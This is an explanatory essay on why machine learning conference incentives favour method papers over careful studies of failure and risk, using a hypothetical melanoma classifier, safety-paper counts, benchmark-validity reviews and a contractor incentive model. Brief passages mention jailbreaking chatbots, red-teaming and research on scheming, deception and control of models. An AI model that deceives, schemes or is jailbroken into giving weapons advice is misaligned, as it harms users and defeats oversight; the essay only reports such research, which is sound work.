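# Why machine learning research incentives under-produce careful studies of failure and risk

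## How machine learning research is published, and what counts as a study of failure

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn a task from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Much of the field's research presents new methods with evidence that they beat earlier ones. Other work asks when and why such systems fail, or how they could cause harm. Some researchers believe the field produces too little of this second kind of work because it doesn't reward it enough. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, argued that reviewers rely too heavily on predictive performance, roughly how often a system's answers are right, and urged the field to publish more results in which a method did not outperform others. (They admit that reviewers had rejected some of their own papers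 for uncompetitive results.) Judging this complaint requires knowing how the field selects papers and what should count as a study of failure.

### From deadline to decision

The three dominant machine learning conferences are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in April, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) in December. A machine learning conference paper counts as the real publication, as a journal article does in most sciences, where a conference talk is a preview. Reviewers judge the full text, and an accepted paper enters the permanent record.

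Suppose a team has devised a new way to train an image classifier, a program that assigns pictures to categories. Their classifier sorts photographs of moles into melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and harmless. The team plans to submit a paper to NeurIPS 2026. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set the deadline for abstracts at 4 May and for full papers at 6 May. The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) limits the main text to nine pages and forbids it to reveal who wrote it. The team also declares what type of contribution it is making. NeurIPS expects most authors to choose "General", but the list includes "Negative Results".

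Reviewers are researchers, often with their own papers under review at the same conference. They bid on the submissions they want to read, and the conference uses the bids to assign papers. In 2026 they had from 29 May to 25 June to write their reviews, according to the NeurIPS (2026) calendar for its Evaluations & Datasets track, which follows the same timetable. Each reviewer rates the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives an overall score from 1 to 6. A 4 overall means "borderline accept", and a 6 requires a technically flawless paper with groundbreaking impact.

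An area chair, a more experienced researcher, oversees the reviews for a batch of papers. ICML looks for area chairs who have reviewed extensively and know several sub-areas of the field well. In 2026, NeurIPS began having area chairs write a first assessment, or meta-review, before the authors reply. In it, the area chair tells the authors whether the paper is likely to be rejected, depends on a few open questions, or is almost certain to be accepted. For the mole paper, the open question might concern a missing comparison with an obvious rival.

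The authors then write a rebuttal of up to 10,000 characters per review. They may report new results but cannot revise the paper, and the recommendation still rests on the original submission. Discussion follows, first with the authors and then without them. Reviewers often disagree, and the area chair settles the matter in consultation with a senior area chair. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) states that area chairs' judgment largely determines the program. The team learns the decision on 24 September, twenty weeks after submitting.

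If a conference rejects a paper, the team revises it and tries the next conference. NeurIPS forbids authors to submit a paper to another archival venue while it is under review, so a rejected paper goes to one conference at a time, which can easily take a year. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of every accepted paper, but it makes a rejected paper public only if its authors opt in within two weeks. Authors may post a preprint, a public version that no reviewer has approved, at any time. Even so, outsiders see only some of the rejected papers, which makes it hard to find out whether reviewers reject studies of failure more often than other papers.

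### Why conferences matter, and how many papers they take

Machine learning has journals, such as the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, that take papers all year. Yet 88 papers from these two journals and the *Annals of Statistics* were also presented at NeurIPS 2026, which offers this option partly to give them "increased visibility" (NeurIPS, 2026).

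Conference papers also carry more weight than journal papers for jobs and funding. The evidence is mostly indirect and comes from what institutions publicize. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, in *Illinois AI research among the top five most-published at NeurIPS 2025*, cited its high number of accepted papers as proof of strength and leadership. Aarhus University, in *Major success at ICML 2026 with 13 accepted papers* (2026), wrote of "a major research milestone". These announcements don't show how hiring committees vote, but they suggest that departments want staff who publish at these conferences. Speed probably explains much of the preference. Conferences set a fixed decision date within about five months, so a doctoral student who needs a job next year can plan around it.

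The latest official figures come from ICLR's retrospective on the year's reviewing (2026), ICML's fact sheet for its July meeting (2026), and NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICML does not give an acceptance rate, but it can be calculated from the two totals in the fact sheet.

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
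| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |
| NeurIPS 2025 (main track) | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |

*NeurIPS 2026: Papers That Matter* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026), a blog post for the cloud company Nebius, gives an unofficial count of 7,896 accepted papers at NeurIPS 2026, about 50% more than the year before. Its figure for ICML is 200 below the official one, so the NeurIPS count is best treated as approximate.

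Acceptance rates make review look harsher than it is, because they count submissions that never received a full decision. At ICLR, authors withdrew 5,042 submissions, and the organizers rejected another 779 without a full decision for breaches such as citing papers that do not exist. Of the 13,763 papers that received a decision, 39% were accepted.

Submissions to machine learning conferences have grown very fast, and the supply of reviewers has not kept up. Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, an unofficial tally, shows NeurIPS submissions rising from 1,678 in 2014 to 15,671 in 2024. ICML submissions roughly doubled in a single year, if Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* is right to count 12,107 for 2025. Su and Su, ICML's integrity chairs, observed in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the number of good reviewers grows much more slowly than the number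 of papers. The fact sheet from ICLR (2026) shows that submissions rose by 68% between 2025 and 2026 while reviewers rose by 18%, although the conference doubled its number of area chairs.

### Benchmarks, baselines and repeated experiments

To persuade reviewers, the mole team has to show that its training method works on a benchmark, a fixed task with a fixed scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems on equal terms. Suppose the benchmark is a set of 10,000 photographs, half of them showing melanomas, and the score is the share that a classifier sorts correctly. The best score reported so far is 90.0%. Researchers call this the state of the art, and it may top a leaderboard, a public ranking by score. The new classifier reaches 90.4%.

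The baseline is the existing method that the team compares its own with. A baseline is weak if a better method was available, or if more careful tuning would have improved it. If the team spent two months tuning its own classifier and an afternoon tuning the old one, the 0.4-point difference might reflect only the extra effort.

A higher benchmark score also does not necessarily make a system more useful. Karl and colleagues contrast machine learning with medicine, where a drug that cures more patients, and cures them sooner, is clearly better. A classifier that gains a point on ImageNet or CIFAR, two popular collections of everyday photographs, may not help anyone with a practical problem.

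Other researchers can check the team's result in two ways. In a reproduction, they use the same photographs, and the same code if they can get it, to see whether they get 90.4% again. In a replication, they test the claim by writing their own version of the method or by trying it on photographs from another hospital. A result can be reproduced but fail to replicate, for example, if the method's advantage disappears on photographs taken with a different camera.

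### The kinds of failure study

A failure study is research whose main result shows that a system, method or published claim fails, under what conditions and, if possible, why. A risk study examines how an AI system could cause harm, whether or not any harm has occurred. The two overlap, and the literature on failure in the broad sense includes at least six kinds of work.

| Kind of study | Main result | With the mole classifier |
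|---|---|---|
| New method that did not work | A promising idea brings no improvement | After a fair comparison, the new training method does no better than the old one |
| Existing method worse than believed | A respected method has a weakness that earlier tests missed | The state-of-the-art classifier overlooks melanomas in phone pictures |
| Replication | A published claim does not survive a new test | A second team rebuilds the classifier and gets 84% at another hospital |
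| Refutation | A specific published claim is wrong or misleading | Critics find the same patients in the training photographs and the test photographs, which inflates the score |
| Stress test of a deployed system | A product already in use breaks down under hard or hostile conditions | Testers feed a clinic's app blurred, badly lit and doctored pictures |
| Study of possible harm | A system could hurt people by a route the authors trace | Researchers estimate how many cancers would go untreated if patients trusted the app and skipped the doctor |

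The boundaries of what counts as a study of failure are not sharp. A replication that succeeds is not a study of failure, but nobody knows the outcome when the work begins. A study of possible harm may concern a system that works exactly as its makers intended.

Karl and colleagues use a narrower scheme that covers only negative results, meaning findings that a method does not do what people hoped or claimed. They separate new methods that fail to beat the state of the art from existing methods that turn out worse than expected, and they think the field is more receptive to papers about existing methods. Their example is a 1994 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues on recurrent neural networks, which process sequences step by step. The signal used to correct such a network fades as it travels back through the steps, so the network struggles to learn connections between distant parts of a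 sequence. Bengio and colleagues analyzed this fault at length, and it became one of the best-known problems in the field. Karl and colleagues also cite a 2021 review by Michael Roberts and others of models for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course. Roberts and colleagues identified 2,212 relevant studies, examined the 62 that passed a quality screening, and found no model fit for clinical use.

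Karl and colleagues also define a negative result formally. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is usually that a proposed method does not perform significantly better than existing ones on a relevant set of problems, and a result is negative when the experiment gives no grounds to reject that assumption. This definition lets in a good deal of poor work, because an experiment can fail to detect an improvement simply by being too small. Concluding that there is no worthwhile improvement requires a test sensitive enough to have detected one.

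### What makes a failure study careful

Suppose someone posts online forty photographs that the mole classifier got wrong. A classifier that scores 90% on 10,000 photographs makes a thousand mistakes, so its published score already implied that such photographs exist. Because the forty were hand-picked, they can't be used to estimate how often the errors occur elsewhere or to establish what causes them. Lists of bad outputs are still useful because they can suggest what to investigate. A reader of this one might notice that most of the missed melanomas appear without a ruler. Doctors often lay a small ruler beside a mole that worries them, so the classifier may have learned to treat a ruler as a sign of melanoma.

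To turn that hunch into a careful study, researchers would write down the claim that the classifier misses melanomas more often when the photograph shows no ruler. They would do this before looking at any new data, because photographs differ in many ways and some of those differences can seem to matter by chance. If researchers checked twenty irrelevant features, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, they would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

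Next they need strong baselines. If they test only an outdated classifier, its makers can reply that newer ones don't have the problem, so the study should include the best available systems, properly tuned. It should also include dermatologists. Melanomas photographed without a ruler may be the ones that didn't look suspicious to clinicians, and if dermatologists also miss more of these than of melanomas photographed with one, part of the gap comes from the difficulty of the cases.

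The next step is to estimate the uncertainty. Suppose the classifier misses 40 of 500 melanomas with a ruler and 110 of 500 without. The miss rates are 8% and 22%, a gap of 14 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error puts the true gap between about 10 and 18 points, so the finding is solid. The team's original improvement, from 90.0% to 90.4%, is much less certain. With 10,000 test photographs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.42 points, as large as the gain. (This treats the two scores as independent. Comparing the classifiers photograph by photograph would usually narrow the margin, while retraining them from different random starting points would add some variation.) Karl and colleagues cite an analysis of contests on the competition site Kaggle in which the winners' gains were, in several cases, smaller than the noise in the evaluation.

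So far the study has shown a correlation between rulers and misses. To test the cause, the researchers can edit the pictures, painting the ruler out of the first 500 and pasting one into the others. If misses rise in the first group and fall in the second, the ruler is the cause, since the moles have not changed. As a control, the researchers can paste in a blank strip of the same size, in case the classifier is reacting to traces of the editing.

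The paper ends with the limits of its findings. The photographs may come from two hospitals and show mostly light skin. The study does not show that any patient was harmed, because a doctor may catch what the classifier misses.

The reviewing guidelines that NeurIPS (2026) wrote for negative results ask for some of the same things. A paper must support a disappointing result with deeper analysis, through either a proof or careful experiments guided by a hypothesis, but it need not offer a remedy. The result must also change how people think about an important question and contradict a common belief. These last two requirements test how interesting the result is rather than how carefully it was studied. The ruler study could meet every standard of care and still fall short if most readers had already suspected the rulers. It could instead be submitted to a separate NeurIPS track, such as the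 reproducibility challenge described in *MLRC 2026* (2026), or to the main track under its general guidelines, which count new insight into existing methods as a form of originality.

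## How many papers study failure and risk

No conference reports how many failure studies it accepts. The closest substitute is a count of papers on AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the web forum LessWrong, covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. A few years ago it was roughly true that the main conferences hardly published such work, but it no longer is. It is harder to establish how many of these papers study a failure, and how carefully they do so.

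### Safety papers at the main conferences

The team behind the post used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots), to sort each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class was fairly narrow, centering on the most advanced systems and on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. A study showing that a mole classifier relies on rulers would probably have gone into the reliability class, so the count of safety papers leaves out a good deal of research on failure.

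| Year | Safety share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 row leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place, so 999 is not a full year's total. Adding NeurIPS would probably change the percentage little, because the three conferences have similar shares.

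Most of the growth came from researchers with no visible tie to organizations that specialize in safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organization or funder on the team's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the team could retrieve did, or 16%. The team estimates that it missed about a tenth of affiliations. Even so, the trend is evidence against the idea that people write safety papers only when a dedicated funder pays them.

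Interpretability, which examines a model's inner workings to explain its behavior, is the largest subject, with 657 papers. Alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their makers intend, has 457, and adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to cause errors, has 298. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses, has 286. Research closer to the worst risks is much rarer. The team found 55 papers on dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could, say, help someone make a weapon, and 34 on scheming and deception by models. Nine concern control, meaning safeguards meant to hold even if a model acts to evade them. Only five concern model organisms, models that researchers train to have a fault so that they can study it.

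In 69,290 papers from ten conferences, *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found a similar rise, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The paper mainly argues that the safety field ignores harm to Black people. The two counts are not fully independent, since both used DeepSeek models and similar definitions. But Silva also had another developer's model sort a sample of the papers, and its results matched 98% of the first-stage decisions about which papers to keep, so the overall trend looks solid.

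The counts for small categories are less reliable. Silva found 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk combined, while the LessWrong team found 101 at fewer conferences. Papers from 2026 may explain much of the gap, but a few misclassified abstracts also distort a count of thirty far more than a count of six hundred.

Neither count shows how reviewers treat safety research. The safety share of accepted papers could rise even if reviewers accepted safety papers half as often as other papers, if safety submissions grew fast enough. The LessWrong team also points out that much safety research appears in workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which its count leaves out. Reading only abstracts can miss some relevant papers and overcount others. A paper on a new method may contain a good failure analysis that its abstract omits, and an abstract may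 mention safety mainly to make a method sound important.

### Why other counts give different shares

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, gives a much lower figure. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that only about 2% of AI research between 2018 and 2023, or some 45,000 articles, was about safety.

The dates explain most of the difference. From 2019 to 2023 the three conferences accepted 22,661 papers, and the LessWrong team classed 215 of them (0.9%) as safety papers. ETO's share over nearly the same years was about twice as large.

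ETO's definition raises its share because it counts research on making AI systems do their job in real-world conditions "with minimal adverse side effects", including work on robustness, explainability and unwanted bias. The LessWrong team put much of that work in other classes. ETO's denominator probably lowers the share. If 45,000 articles are 2% of the total, the total is more than two million, and many of those articles presumably apply AI to another subject, such as crop yields, without covering what could go wrong.

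The number of papers counted can depend heavily on the definition used. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives 992 papers on "responsible AI" at leading conferences in 2023, almost ten times the LessWrong team's 101 safety papers for that year. Part of the difference may be that the two counts cover different conferences.

The count depends most on whether it includes ethics papers, because a study of how hiring software discriminates is also a study of risk. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics and found them almost evenly split, with 2,874 purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and the rest mixed. In Silva's data, ethics papers made up another 6.0% of accepted papers in 2025, bringing the combined share of safety and ethics papers to 12.4%, or about one in eight.

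### Citations to safety research

According to ETO, the average safety article had received 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article, which is evidence against the claim that this work goes unrewarded. Interest also seems to be growing. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) reports that safety and robustness topics had the steepest growth in both publications and citations between 2020 and 2025.

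Averages can mislead, though, because a few articles collect most of the citations. According to the tables in ETO's *AI safety*, which cover 2019 to 2024, American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles, which averaged 48.1 citations. Of these, 1,643 ranked among the most-cited tenth of safety articles worldwide and averaged 235.3. So 14% of the articles drew about two-thirds of the citations, and the rest averaged about 18. Citations to AI articles in general are probably just as uneven, so this doesn't explain the gap between 28 and 16, but a typical safety paper is cited far less than the average suggests.

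ETO's comparison also doesn't adjust for who wrote an article or where it appeared. Safety articles with American authors average almost four times as many citations as those with Indian authors. If safety research comes more often from famous universities and companies, some of its citation advantage may be due to those institutions rather than to the subject.

A high average citation count doesn't show that reviewers treat these papers fairly, either. If reviewers hold failure studies to a higher standard than other papers, only the best will be accepted, and those will tend to be cited more. And because ETO's definition includes new methods for making AI more robust, some of the citations probably come from later papers that use those methods as baselines. Even so, it is hard to argue that other researchers ignore safety work.

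### How many of these papers study a failure

A paper on AI safety need not study a failure at all. A paper on alignment training can propose a method, show that it scores higher on a benchmark than earlier methods, and stop there. It then has the same form as the mole team's paper, with a safety score in place of accuracy. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, while under 1% drew on evidence from deployed systems. Only 11% of the abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, even in a single sentence. (Catastrophic risk alone did not qualify.)

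Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, came closer to counting failure studies. They collected almost 250,000 papers from 2022 to early 2025 and used keywords to pick out 64,110 that might concern language models. They then used a language model to rate how much each abstract discussed such models' limitations.

| Rating | What the abstract does | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not mention language models | 12,277 | 19.2% |
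| 1 | Mentions them, but not their limitations | 12,430 | 19.4% |
| 2 | Mentions a limitation briefly, for example to justify a new method | 24,721 | 38.6% |
| 3 | Discusses one or two limitations, but not as its main focus | 7,331 | 11.4% |
| 4 | Makes limitations a major focus | 6,758 | 10.5% |
| 5 | Deals entirely with limitations | 559 | 0.9% |

Kostikova and colleagues report that by early 2025 over 30% of papers on language models discussed limitations, but this counts every paper rated 3 or higher for how much it discussed them. Only papers rated 4 or 5 could count as failure studies. Among language model papers rated above 0, 14% were rated 4 or 5 and 1% were entirely about limitations, so the share of failure studies is probably between 1% and 14%. The model that rated the papers agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with one another, but its errors tended to be too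 high, so 14% is more likely an overestimate than an underestimate.

The most common rating by far is 2, which means that many researchers point out a failure in order to introduce the method that is supposed to fix it. To do this, they need to know something about failures, but they don't need to find out how often they happen or why.

Two papers that Kostikova and colleagues use as examples show how varied this work is. One introduces ECLIPSE, a technique for jailbreaking chatbots (getting them to produce content they should refuse) that succeeded 92% of the time on average across four models. The paper exposes a failure, but it also offers a new method and a high score, which conferences already reward. The other, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tests existing methods for detecting what a model believes and shows that they don't generalize to new cases. The complaint about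 incentives mostly concerns papers like the second, but a count of abstracts on limitations cannot distinguish the two kinds.

### How careful the evaluations are

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well researchers build benchmarks, focusing mainly on construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. After a keyword search and a first screening by a language model, 29 experts reviewed the 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one.

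Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Readers of the others can easily mistake noise for progress, as they might with the mole team's gain of 0.4 points. Just 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. Although 78% defined what they set out to measure, nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness".

At least 27% of the benchmarks drew some of their questions from whatever data was readily available. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model could do well on it and still struggle with larger numbers.

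All 445 papers had passed peer review at a leading conference, so reviewers evidently don't insist on these precautions. That fits the view that the field's incentives discourage careful evaluation more than evaluation in general. But Bean and colleagues did not review papers that propose new methods, and those may be no more careful. Some judgments were also difficult. When two experts read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

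Reviews of narrower groups of papers have found similar gaps. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) found that 21 of 28 results reported in evaluations of AI for hiring were single numbers with no indication of how much they might vary. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers on alignment. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample was very small and had only one coder, and the margin of error allows for up to 28% of alignment papers citing such a check.

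*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. It found that 81% tested only for risks that researchers already knew about, and 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass rates. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Almost all (94%) acknowledged some uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer. Only 34% stated which risks they covered.

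A pass rate also doesn't account for how often a problem arises in practice. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. For example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests involving self-harm and 84.8% of those involving sexual content, but the sexual requests were more than a hundred times as common in a collection of real conversations. The formula gives about one unrefused self-harm request in 90,000 queries and one unrefused sexual request in 110. (The paper prints a much lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its own formula.) These results give a better idea of what users will encounter than the two refusal rates, which look similar, but they don't measure harm, since some of the answers may have been harmless.

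More careful work can change what a benchmark score appears to mean. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated each of five popular safety benchmarks into its prompts and its scorer, a second model instructed to judge the answers. They collected answers from 13 models to all five sets of prompts and had every scorer judge the same answers. ForbiddenQuestions' scorer rated 97% of the answers to its own prompts unsafe, while JailbreakBench's scorer rated only about 12% of the same answers unsafe.

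The models at the top and bottom of the safety ranking mostly stayed there whichever combination of prompts and scorer Khan and Hadfield-Menell used. The order in the middle was much less stable, and one model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 places. Changing the scorer altered the results more than changing the prompts did for eight of the 13 models, a pattern they call suggestive. A buyer choosing between two mid-ranked models could therefore get different answers from different benchmarks.

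### How missing negative results could mislead policymakers

Regulators rely partly on published research, so gaps in it could lead them to write bad rules. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) argue in *Reproducibility* that researchers seldom publish negative results because journals and conferences often reject them, writing them up takes time away from other work, and few people cite them. As a result, they say, officials see mostly successes and get a poor picture of what AI systems cannot do, and companies can exploit the confusion to shape regulation in their own interest.

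Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to require a filter meant to stop chatbots from giving advice on weapons. Ten teams test it. Eight easily get around it and move on to other projects without publishing, while two get good results and publish them. The regulator sees only the two favorable papers and makes the filter compulsory. If instead eight teams failed to get dangerous advice out of a chatbot and only the two that succeeded published, the regulator would overestimate the danger.

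Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams take their main precedent from economics. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which reported that a country's annual growth falls by about two percent once its external debt reaches 60% of its national income. By some accounts, European governments used the paper to justify spending cuts after the financial crisis. Other economists later tried to replicate it and found missing data and calculation errors. Their corrected analysis showed no relationship between debt and growth that held across countries.

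This precedent is weaker than it first appears, because it involves a published paper whose mistakes misled people, whereas the argument concerns negative results that nobody published. The paper's effect on policy is also unclear, since the European Union's 60% limit on government debt dates from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. A more persuasive precedent would be a case from AI in which officials adopted a safeguard that several teams had privately found useless.

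The mechanism is still plausible, but publishing more negative results would help only if the studies were good. An experiment too small to detect a filter's benefit could lead officials to drop a filter that works.

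## What counts as a contribution, and how this shapes the choice of project

Whether researchers undertake a failure study in the first place depends partly on what other researchers regard as a contribution. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, looked for those standards in the 100 most-cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They reasoned that authors write conference papers to persuade reviewers, so the merits that authors stress are a good guide to what the field admires.

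### What influential papers present as their merits

Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and marked every quality that a sentence described as desirable. They started with a short list of ethical principles and user rights and added other values as they found them. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences.

| Value | Share of papers that stress it |
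|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalization (working on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

The papers discussed societal needs and harms much less often. Of the 100, 68 mentioned no societal need, and 17 named one without explaining how the work would serve it. The other 15 gave at least a partial explanation. One paper discussed how its work might do harm, and one more mentioned the possibility. Even papers on face-swapping and on identifying people in images did not mention possible harms.

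The annotators agreed well on the ratings for harm (0.79 out of 1) but only moderately on which values a paper stressed (0.45). The weaker agreement on values hardly affects the ranking, because the leading values are so common. Birhane and colleagues found that these papers rarely criticized others, but they read only successful papers and could not see what happened to critical ones. Their data therefore don't show whether the field denies credit for novelty to work that criticizes harmful datasets and goals.

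These figures only cover papers up to 2019, when safety papers made up 0.3% of those accepted at the main conferences. Highly cited papers are also atypical, because a method that others use as a baseline gets cited almost automatically.

Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) took a broader but shallower look in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*. They ran word lists over 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, after checking the lists against sentences they had labeled by hand. Computer vision papers stressed performance, generalizability and novelty, much as one would expect from the earlier study. But in the AI subfields, seven of the ten values became more common over the decade, so authors seem to be stating the merits of their work more openly in general. Word lists miss subtler statements, as Birhane and colleagues found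 when they tried automatic methods. Neither study covers papers published after 2022, so neither can show whether the recent growth of safety research has changed what authors stress.

### Performance as a stand-in for worth

Karl and colleagues argue that performance dominates because it became an "easily measurable stand-in" for a paper's worth. Conferences ask reviewers to judge significance, relevance and novelty, which are all hard to gauge, whereas anyone can compare two benchmark scores. As more papers with improved scores appear, researchers become less inclined to submit anything else.

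In their view, this distorts researchers' choice of projects. The field would benefit if people re-implemented existing methods and compared them on equal terms, but few do, because the same effort spent on a new method is much more likely to lead to a publication. Researchers who must publish regularly avoid speculative ideas. When an idea fails, nobody hears about it, so other teams spend time and computing power trying it too.

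Karl and colleagues discuss four objections to publishing papers without positive findings. One is that such papers would lower the quality of the literature. They concede that the average paper with a performance gain probably has more impact than the average paper without one, but compare a reviewer who looks only at performance to a model that predicts from a single noisy feature. Another objection is that a failure in one setting teaches little, since poor tuning or a programming error may have caused it. They answer that lucky settings and hand-picked datasets can just as easily produce a gain, so both kinds of paper need careful experiments.

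Skeptics might also say that some new proxy, such as a fashionable topic, would replace performance, or that reviewers would accept only the negative results that suit current trends. Karl and colleagues reply that positive results already suffer from both problems, and they trust peer review to deal with them. This is their weakest answer, because they themselves complain that reviewers take shortcuts.

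In a model by Bobtcheff and others, researchers who compete to publish themselves gain from publishing negative results only if the competition is not too intense. Machine learning, whose conferences each receive about 20,000 submissions, may be too competitive for that.

### The arithmetic of choosing a project

A researcher who wants a career can roughly compare two projects by multiplying the chance of acceptance by the reward for an accepted paper, then dividing by the time the project takes. The numbers below are invented for a researcher who submits each paper to up to three conferences and gets the same reward for every acceptance.

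| | Method paper | Failure study |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 6 months | 9 months |
| Chance of acceptance per round | 25% | 15% |
| Chance of acceptance within three rounds | 58% | 39% |
| Accepted papers per year of work | 1.16 | 0.51 |

The 58% is the chance of acceptance within three submissions if each has a 75% chance of rejection (1 − 0.75³). The method paper yields about 2.2 times as many expected acceptances per month. Over a five-year doctorate, a student who wrote only method papers could expect nearly six acceptances, and one who wrote only failure studies between two and three.

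The longer project time and the lower acceptance rate contribute about equally to this gap, so fairer reviewing could remove only part of it. If reviewers treated both papers alike, the method paper would still yield 1.5 times as much because it takes six months instead of nine.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. The 25% is close to real acceptance rates, but nobody knows the true figure for failure studies, because conferences don't publish rejections by type of paper. Rewards may differ too. If a failure study were worth 1.75 times as much, which is the ratio of citations between safety articles and AI articles in general, the method paper's lead would shrink to about 1.3. Some method projects also never reach submission because the method does not work. If a researcher abandons one idea after three months for every idea that succeeds, a submitted method paper really costs nine months,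 and the lead falls to 1.5. (A failure study can come to nothing as well, if the system turns out to work.)

### Why a negative finding takes longer to establish

The extra three months in the example reflect a real difficulty with negative results. If the mole team's new training method scores no better than the old one, a skeptical reader will wonder whether the team chose bad settings, made a programming error, or tested on the wrong photographs. To rule these out, the team has to try many settings, run its program on a problem with a known answer, and repeat the experiment on other collections of photographs. Karl and colleagues consider open, well-written code even more important for negative results than for positive ones, because readers need to be sure that a surprising failure does not come from a poor implementation.

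A successful team faces fewer of these questions because a badly broken program seldom beats the state of the art, although some mistakes, such as letting test photographs into the training set, do raise scores. The reply about lucky settings also leaves out a logical difference, which is that one good setting is enough to show that a method can work, but no single bad setting shows that it can't.

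Ruling out a small improvement also takes more test data. Suppose both classifiers score exactly 90% and the team wants to rule out an improvement of 0.4 points. By the usual 95% margin of error, it needs about 43,000 test photographs instead of 10,000. A team that claims a gain of 0.4 points should meet a similar standard, but reviewers often don't ask for one, judging by how rarely the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues examined included statistical tests.

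All this applies mainly to new methods that did not work. Showing that an existing system can fail may take very little work, since a single prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon is proof enough. It takes much more work to find out how often the system fails, under what conditions, and why. We should therefore expect many papers that demonstrate a failure and far fewer that explain one.

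### Effort goes where the reward is

Economists have studied the same problem in schools and factories. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test. Factory workers paid by the piece may similarly neglect quality.

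One of their proofs concerns a homeowner who hires a contractor. The contractor divides effort between quality, which the homeowner cannot measure, and punctuality, which she can. The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The cost to the contractor depends only on total effort, however the contractor divides it.
- Up to a certain amount, the contractor is happy to work without a bonus.
- The job is worthless if no effort at all goes into quality.

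Now suppose the homeowner offers a bonus for punctuality. However small the bonus, the contractor earns more from an hour spent on punctuality than from an hour spent on quality, so every hour goes to punctuality and the job is worthless. Under a fixed wage, the contractor has no reason to prefer either task, so will divide the time as the homeowner asks. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though punctuality is valuable and measurable.

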